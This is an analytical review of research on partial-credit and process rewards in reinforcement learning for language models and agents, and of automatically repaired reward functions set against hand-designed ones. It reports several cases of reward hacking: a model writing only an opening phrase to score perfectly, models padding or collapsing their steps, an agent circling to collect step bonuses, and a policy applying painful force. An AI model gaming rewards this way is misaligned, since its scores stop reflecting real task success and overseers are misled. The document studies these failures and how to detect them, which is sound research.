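Scoring a solution by its worst step doesn't make a judge safe to train against. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO on competition problems, using only a process reward model's scores. One of their two judges scored each solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the model was getting a perfect score from this judge but solving none of the problems. It had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical errors to penalize.

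With the other judge, which estimates the chance of success, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43 percent of the gain disappeared, so a large part of it came from style. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were very hard for it, so it had little chance of raising its score by solving them correctly. A stronger model might have found correct solutions before it found these tricks.

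Process rewards have also improved accuracy. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that explains its verdict on each step and then decides whether the whole solution is right. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this judge averaged 47.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for one trained on known correct answers. Some of the benchmarks are small, and on two of them the difference was a single problem out of 30.

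That result, however, came from a reward of 1 or 0 based on the judge's final verdict, so the judge checked the steps but gave no partial credit for them. When Rahman and colleagues based 40 percent of the reward on the share of steps marked correct, the results were the worst of the four versions they tried. The model had learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with three correct steps out of four scores 0.75 on that part of the reward, but adding 16 trivial correct steps raises the score to 0.95.

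Another version divided the step rewards by the number of steps, which led the model to put its whole solution into one step. The best version used the step marks only to decide which parts of a solution to update, skipping correct steps in failed solutions and incorrect steps in successful ones. On three of the benchmarks, it averaged 44.0 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for the final verdict alone and 38 percent for known answers. This version also needed a penalty to stop the model from adding steps.

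Outcome rewards are especially sparse when an agent must take dozens of actions on a computer. *Tev* (2026) puts an untrained open model's success rate on such tasks at about 10 percent or lower. At a success rate of 5 percent, 66 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success. *T1* (2026) rewards an agent for the number of automatic checks its work passes. Training raised the agent's completion rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 49.4 to 64.0 percent. Since the benchmark counts only completed tasks, partial credit evidently didn't stop the agent from finishing them. But the comparison is only with the starting model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from partial credit.

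*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) cites more direct evidence from an earlier system, RLAnything. On tasks that included coding, text games and operating graphical interfaces, adding step scores to the outcome reward consistently beat using the outcome reward alone. After each action, the judge in OpenClaw-RL receives the result, such as an error message. This gives it more information than the wording of an argument would, which may partly explain why step scores look more useful for these agents than for mathematics.

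### What separates the safe cases from the harmful ones

A higher partial score doesn't always mean the agent is closer to success. In the task with 20 two-way choices, each right choice leaves fewer to make, so an agent with more right choices is closer to finishing. But in Sudoku, if a model writes a wrong digit early and never revises it, it can't solve the grid, yet each later right digit still adds to its score.

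A designer can test whether a partial-credit score measures progress before training on it. The designer stops a sample of attempts halfway, records their partial scores, and has the current policy finish several times from each stopping point. If attempts with higher scores don't succeed more often, the score isn't measuring progress. If the policy never succeeds from any of these points, the test requires a stronger policy.

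**Can the agent collect partial credit repeatedly?** If each correct step earns a reward, a model can keep increasing its total by writing more steps, just as the DoorKey agent could by repeatedly opening and closing its door. Rewarding each milestone only once limits the total, and potential-based shaping takes the reward back when the agent retreats.

Even a limited payment can favour near misses. Suppose success pays 1 and partial credit adds at most c. A policy that succeeds on a share q of attempts and otherwise earns nothing averages q(1 + c), while a policy that always narrowly fails can earn almost c. The near misses win if

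q < c / (1 + c).

This happens only when the success rate is below about 9 percent if c is 0.1, or below 50 percent if c is 1. A smaller c is therefore safer, but the risk is still greatest when success is rare, which is also when designers most want to add partial credit. In GRPO, a small c helps only in groups that contain a success, because when every answer fails, standardising the scores removes the effect of c's size.

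Once an agent succeeds fairly often, it can learn from the outcome alone. At a success rate of 20 percent, about 83 percent of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. The designer can then withdraw partial credit, which restores the original best policy, as fading out the advice does in PIES.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested this on a travel-planning task by comparing a dense reward, a less dense one, a success-only reward and a reward that moved from dense to success-only during training. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), smaller models benefited from the staged reward, while larger ones learned faster with a simple dense one. A designer therefore can't assume that a schedule tuned on a small model will suit a large one.

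Some methods avoid rewarding failures by tying partial credit to success. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for training models to write code that rewards good reasoning only when the code works. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for states and actions that tend to occur in successful attempts, and proves that the best policy under this reward is also best under the outcome reward. Both methods need some successes, so they are better suited to speeding up slow learning than to starting it.

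### An experiment that would settle a given case

For Sudoku, the missing test would use only 9×9 puzzles at first, where the warmed-up model solves about 2 percent. Researchers could train copies of that model in four ways:

- with the whole-grid reward alone
- with partial credit throughout
- with partial credit until the model solves 20 percent of the puzzles, then the whole-grid reward alone
- with the whole-grid reward and the adaptive curriculum, which would add the smaller grids

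Each version should generate the same number of answers, including those the curriculum uses for testing. The researchers would run each version five times, track the share of unseen puzzles it solved completely, and continue until that share levelled off.

If the model trained with partial credit throughout improved sooner than the one trained on the whole-grid reward but levelled off below it, partial credit would have sped up early learning but reduced final correctness. If withdrawing the credit removed that gap, the harm would have come from keeping it too long. If the partial score rose but the model solved no more puzzles, the credit would not have helped. If the curriculum matched or beat the other versions with the same compute, there would be no reason to use partial credit on this task.

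*AdaC-GRPO* reports a training time of about 30 hours on four GPUs, so 20 runs would take about 25 days on one machine. The same design would work for the memory agents, with a person checking whether each final answer contains the right fact.

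## Automated repair against hand-designed rewards: what the tests show

If a task needs partial credit, someone has to decide what earns it. Wang and colleagues had a language model write one reward program and then debug it using the results of short training runs, which takes less computation than a search like Eureka's. They compared these repaired rewards with hand-designed ones on 13 tasks. On one task, agents trained on the repaired rewards succeeded three times as often as those trained on the hand-designed ones. On most of the others the results were close, and the team's follow-up tests cast doubt on how much the repair contributed.

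### The repair loop

The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, and trained every agent with PPO. On the grid-world tasks, the loop works like this:

1. Give the language model a description of the task and ask for a Python function that calculates the reward. The function can remember earlier events in the episode, so it can pay a bonus just once.
2. Train an agent on that reward in a probe run of 500 episodes.
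3. Stop if the agent succeeds in at least 95 percent of episodes. Otherwise, check the results against a set of warning rules.
4. Show the language model its own code, the success rate, the average reward, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes. Ask for a revised function and return to step 2, for up to three rounds.
5. Discard the probe agents and train a new agent on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

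The program reports reward hacking if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. If both numbers are below 0.1, it reports that the shaping is too weak. A third warning rule detects stalled progress, but it requires more than 1,000 probe episodes, so it could not apply to these runs.

The first rule triggers a warning when an agent succeeds less than 20 percent of the time but has an average reward above 0.5. Reaching the goal in these grid worlds gives a reward of at most 1, so such an agent averages less than 0.2 from the task itself and must get more than 0.3 from bonuses. But an agent can also get bonuses by making real progress. Suppose a DoorKey reward gives 0.3 once for picking up the key and 0.3 once for opening the door. An agent that has learned both steps but not yet reached the goal averages 0.6 with no successes, so it triggers the warning although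 it has learned most of the task.

### What was wrong with the first drafts

Wang and colleagues labelled 49 of the reward functions that had gone through revision, and found three kinds of fault:

- **Reward flooding** (23 functions). A small reward on every step adds up until it outweighs the reward for success.
- **Misread interface** (17 functions). The code misunderstands the environment. For example, it treats action 0 as a direction of travel when it means "turn left", or it reads a field that doesn't exist.
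- **Weak shaping** (1 function). The bonuses are too small to guide the agent.

The other eight were mixed or fitted none of these. When a second language model labelled the same functions, it agreed with the researchers on 35 of the 49 and missed eight of the 23 cases of flooding.

One flooded reward, for the 8×8 version of DoorKey, gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5 percent of episodes. An agent that circles a room and spends one step in four turning collects an average of 0.015 per step. With gamma at 0.99, as in these experiments, its discounted return over a long episode is about 0.015 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.5. An agent that walks to the goal in 30 steps, 20 of them forward, has a discounted return of only about 1.05, with 0.35 from bonuses and 0.7 from the goal. The reward is misspecified because circling earns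 more than reaching the goal. The first warning rule easily catches this case, since 26 forward steps are enough to push an episode's reward above 0.5.

The published example of a repair, also on the 8×8 DoorKey, began with a milder case of flooding. The first draft gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key while the door stayed shut. The probe agent succeeded 29 percent of the time. The language model then replaced the holding bonus with a reward for progress across the grid, and the success rate rose to 67 percent. Next it raised the bonuses for the key and the door, and the rate rose to 78 percent. The last revision removed the progress reward and added a penalty for standing still too long. An agent trained on it for the full 3,000 episodes succeeded 99 percent of the time.

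Under the published thresholds, however, no warning could have appeared in any of these rounds, because the success rate was never below 20 percent. The language model must therefore have worked from its own code, the scores and the fixed list of mistakes, which includes an instruction not to give bonuses on every step.

### Results on 13 tasks

The table gives the average over the last 100 training episodes, usually for ten runs. "First draft" means the language model's reward without revision, and the novelty bonus is Random Network Distillation.

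| Task | No shaping | First draft | Repaired | Hand-designed | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| LavaGap (corrected) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |
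| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 67.5% |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| HalfCheetah (running, return) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 | 1,580 |
| Hopper (hopping, return) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 | 549 |

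Wang and colleagues publish two sets of figures for the LavaGap row. In their main table, the repaired rewards score 88.8 percent, the highest of all. In a later analysis, they correct how they counted successes, and the repaired rewards score 54.4 percent, below the score with no reward shaping.

The agent also did best without shaping on FourRooms, where it has to find a goal somewhere in four connected rooms. Every added reward lowered its success rate, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the bonuses interfered with exploration. On both tasks, the agent's success rate without shaping was well above zero, so it could already learn from the original reward.

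The repaired rewards scored higher than the hand-designed ones on seven tasks and lower on six, but most of the gaps are small. The only large gap is on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key and get through a locked door to an object. At least half of the runs there reached about 100 percent, but one reached 19 percent and another 50 percent. None of the 12 comparisons the researchers chose for formal testing involved a hand-designed reward, and they say explicitly that they don't claim general superiority over human design.

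The novelty bonus results show how easily an untuned baseline can mislead. With its weight fixed at 0.1, the bonus reduced success on the small DoorKey grid from 99.8 to 13.2 percent. Reviewers asked for tests of other weights, and 0.01 gave 100 percent success. On the 8×8 grid, none of the three weights tried got above 1 percent, so bad tuning alone doesn't explain the poor result there.

### Which part of the loop helped

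The repair loop gives the language model more attempts, more training episodes, scores, warnings and a list of mistakes together. Wang and colleagues ran versions with some of these removed.

| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| First draft, trained for 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revisions based on scores alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revisions based on scores and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
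| Best of three separate first drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Full repair, with warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence against the idea that automatic diagnosis drives the improvement. On KeyCorridor, adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised the average by 59 points. The warnings added another 16 points there and 10 on DoorKey, but with ten runs each, neither difference is distinguishable from chance. One run that scored 1 percent pulled down the fixed list's average on DoorKey. The other nine averaged about 97 percent, the same as full repair. A warning might have rescued the failed run, as the researchers point out, or the failure might have been bad luck.

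Picking the best of three drafts without repairing any of them also did well. First drafts for DoorKey tended to work almost perfectly or hardly at all. If each has a 58 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.42³, or about 93 percent, which is almost exactly what the best-of-three procedure achieved. On this task, testing three drafts and keeping the best therefore gives most of the benefit of repair.

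A further control used the same number of language-model calls and training episodes as the full loop. Haiku wrote two drafts, kept the one that did better in a probe run, and wrote two revisions of it using the scores but no warnings. The best of the four was then used for full training. This procedure averaged 98.4 percent on DoorKey and 61.7 percent on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 percent for diagnostic repair, which was tested alongside it. Neither difference is statistically clear, but both favour the procedure without diagnosis.

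That last figure for KeyCorridor is 40 points below the headline result for repair. It came from a different prompt, but other repeats varied too. Five new runs with the original method averaged 55.2 percent, and three more averaged 71 percent. In another test, the researchers switched off the rule for stalled progress, and three runs averaged 18 percent. That rule could never have applied, so the drop from 71 to 18 must be noise. Noise that large also undermines a finding from the same test, that switching off the reward-hacking rule raised KeyCorridor to 100 percent. The researchers take this as a sign of false alarms, which is plausible given how the rule works, but three runs can't establish it.

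### The same first draft, with and without repair

For the strictest test, Wang and colleagues wrote a fuller prompt that explained every action number and data field and warned against common mistakes. They then trained two agents from each first draft of the reward, one without repair and one after it, using the same random seed. They did this ten times for each combination of task and language model.

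| Language model | DoorKey-8×8: first draft | DoorKey-8×8: repaired | KeyCorridor: first draft | KeyCorridor: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons, but this is weaker evidence against repair than it sounds. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four runs improved and the other six stayed the same. Four changes would all go the same way by chance 12.5 percent of the time (2 in 16), so four were too few for a significant result even before the correction.

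First drafts needed less repair when the prompt described the task well or the language model was stronger. Haiku's first drafts scored about 21 points higher on both tasks with the fuller prompt than with the original. Opus 5's first drafts averaged 84 percent on KeyCorridor, against 29 percent for the hand-designed reward. The evidence that a language model can write a better reward than this hand-designed one is therefore stronger than the evidence that the advantage comes from the repair loop.

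### False alarms on Hopper

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. The task has no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero in every episode, while returns on the two locomotion tasks were in the hundreds or thousands. This combination triggered the first warning rule, which reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing parts of the reward that were working.

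Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares the first and second halves of the probe run. It gives a warning if the average return falls by more than 10 percent or changes by less than 5 percent. The false alarms stopped, but the average return on Hopper did not improve. It was 525 with the faulty rule and 472 with the new one. Agents trained on the standard reward for 1,600 episodes, the same total the faulty version used including probes, averaged 882. The robot needed more practice, and the loop had used some of its episodes to rewrite a reward that wasn't the problem.

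To find out when a better reward would help, the researchers trained agents on five language-model rewards for each of four tasks, using the same five random seeds for each reward. Choosing or repairing the reward should help if scores differ mainly between rewards, but not much if they differ mainly between seeds. The choice of reward explained an estimated 96 percent of the variation in scores on DoorKey-8×8, 50 percent on KeyCorridor, 19 percent on Reacher and 7 percent on Hopper. With 25 agents per task, these estimates are rough, and only the DoorKey result is clear. The 95 percent interval for KeyCorridor runs from 0 to 90 percent.

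### Whose reward, and tuned for what?

A claim that an automated method beats human design depends on the hand-designed reward used for comparison. Wang and colleagues say only that theirs had tuned bonus sizes, and don't say how many versions anyone tried. They also trained with the hand-designed reward for 3,000 episodes, while the repair loop used up to 4,500, including probes. On KeyCorridor, 1,500 extra episodes raised the first drafts' score from 31.2 to 54.8 percent. They didn't run the extra episodes with the hand-designed reward, which had scored about the same as those drafts.

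Many other studies use the reward that came with the benchmark as their baseline. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) compares two automated systems with the default rewards in IsaacLab, a robot simulator. A default reward can do worse simply because the learner has changed. The comparison can also favor the human rewards, as in the original Eureka tests, where the learner's settings suited them. Lee and colleagues handled one baseline well by giving training on success alone the same computing budget as their whole search.

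### Who supplies the success score?

Cardenoso and Caarls gave Eureka the same success formulas that they later used to score the results, such as average forward speed for a running robot. A person who had designed a reward for running smoothly as well as fast would be at a disadvantage.

The researchers' own system, LEARN-Opt, has to derive its measure of success from a written description of the task. A language model proposes measures and writes code for them. Three evaluators built this way each pick the best candidate, and the majority decides. This removes some of the human work but lowers performance. The Ant robot's average speed on new random seeds was 5.30 when LEARN-Opt used its own measures, 7.01 when it used the researchers' measures, and 7.04 with the default reward.

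Human judgement made a similar difference in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which describes a system that writes rewards for a car-racing game. With human comments on the selected policies, all ten runs produced a valid driver, and three beat GT Sophy, a strong existing racing agent. Without those comments, only three runs produced a valid driver, and one beat GT Sophy.

The success score can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six automated methods with matched training budgets, and on some tasks it measures success by the benchmark's hand-written reward. Nine of 67 trained humanoid policies earned more than 75 percent of the reward for walking or crawling, but two of the researchers rated the movements and judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much. In a task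 about scratching a patient's itch, one high-scoring policy pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The ratings were a small check, but the scripts' scores and the force reading don't depend on the raters' opinion.

### How many attempts does each side get?

Cardenoso and Caarls report both the average and the best of ten searches, which makes the effect of repeating the search easy to see. Each search trained policies on 40 candidate rewards and returned one of them. The researchers then trained new agents on that reward with four new random seeds.

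| Task | Default reward | Eureka: average | Eureka: best of 10 | LEARN-Opt: average | LEARN-Opt: best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (angle error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
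| Cabinet (share of steps with drawer open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

With each system, the best of ten searches produced a reward that beat the simulator's default on four of the five tasks. On average, however, a single search with either system produced a worse reward than the default on all five. Both systems used a small language model, and stronger models might do better.

The best-of-ten figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the winner by the same scores they report. Ant's speed varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.71, so an average over four seeds has a standard error of about 0.36. If ten rewards were all exactly as good as the default, which averaged 7.04, the highest of their ten averages would be around 7.6 by luck alone. Eureka's best was 7.82 and LEARN-Opt's was 8.07, so luck could account for more than half of the apparent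 gain over the default.

Cardenoso and Caarls point out that picking the luckiest run is legitimate if the aim is one good policy rather than a reusable reward. The human-designed default reward should then get as many attempts. Ten searches produced 400 policies per task, so a fair test would train 400 policies on the default reward and keep the best.

The number of attempts can be much larger. *Text2Touch* (2025) compares human and generated rewards for a robot hand that turns objects by touch. It used 100 generated rewards for each of 20 combinations of prompt and language model, or 2,000 in all. This number favored the generated rewards, but they were simpler than the human one, and the language models had less background information than the human engineers. Liu and colleagues account for the number of attempts better. They also report the best of three complete searches, but the three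 searches together trained 81 candidates, about the same as the 80 they allowed each rival system.

### What a fair comparison would require

These problems suggest the following conditions:

- **The same learner.** Both sides design for the same algorithm, settings and training time. If one side may tune the settings, so may the other.
- **The same information.** The person and the language model see the same task description, interface, success score and probe results.
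- **The same number of attempts.** The count includes probe runs, rejected drafts and repeated searches. Human hours and computing costs appear separately, since people may reasonably trade one for the other.
- **Several human designers.** A single hand-designed reward may be unusually good or bad, and beating one of the faulty rewards that Booth and colleagues collected would mean little.
- **Separate seeds for choosing and testing.** The report gives the average and the spread as well as the best result.
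- **An independent check of behaviour.** Judges who don't know which reward produced a policy watch it perform, in case the success score has a loophole.
- **Enough runs.** Scores on KeyCorridor often vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 38 points. Detecting a difference of 15 points four times out of five would take about 100 runs per side. With ten, the difference would have to be nearly 50 points.

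In the missing experiment, people similar to Booth and colleagues' experts would write rewards for DoorKey and KeyCorridor, using the same probe results and list of common mistakes that the language model received. It would be fairly easy to run, since those experts each tried about as many rewards in under an hour as the repair loop writes. If the list helped people as much as it helped Haiku, the advantage on KeyCorridor would come from the list rather than the automation.
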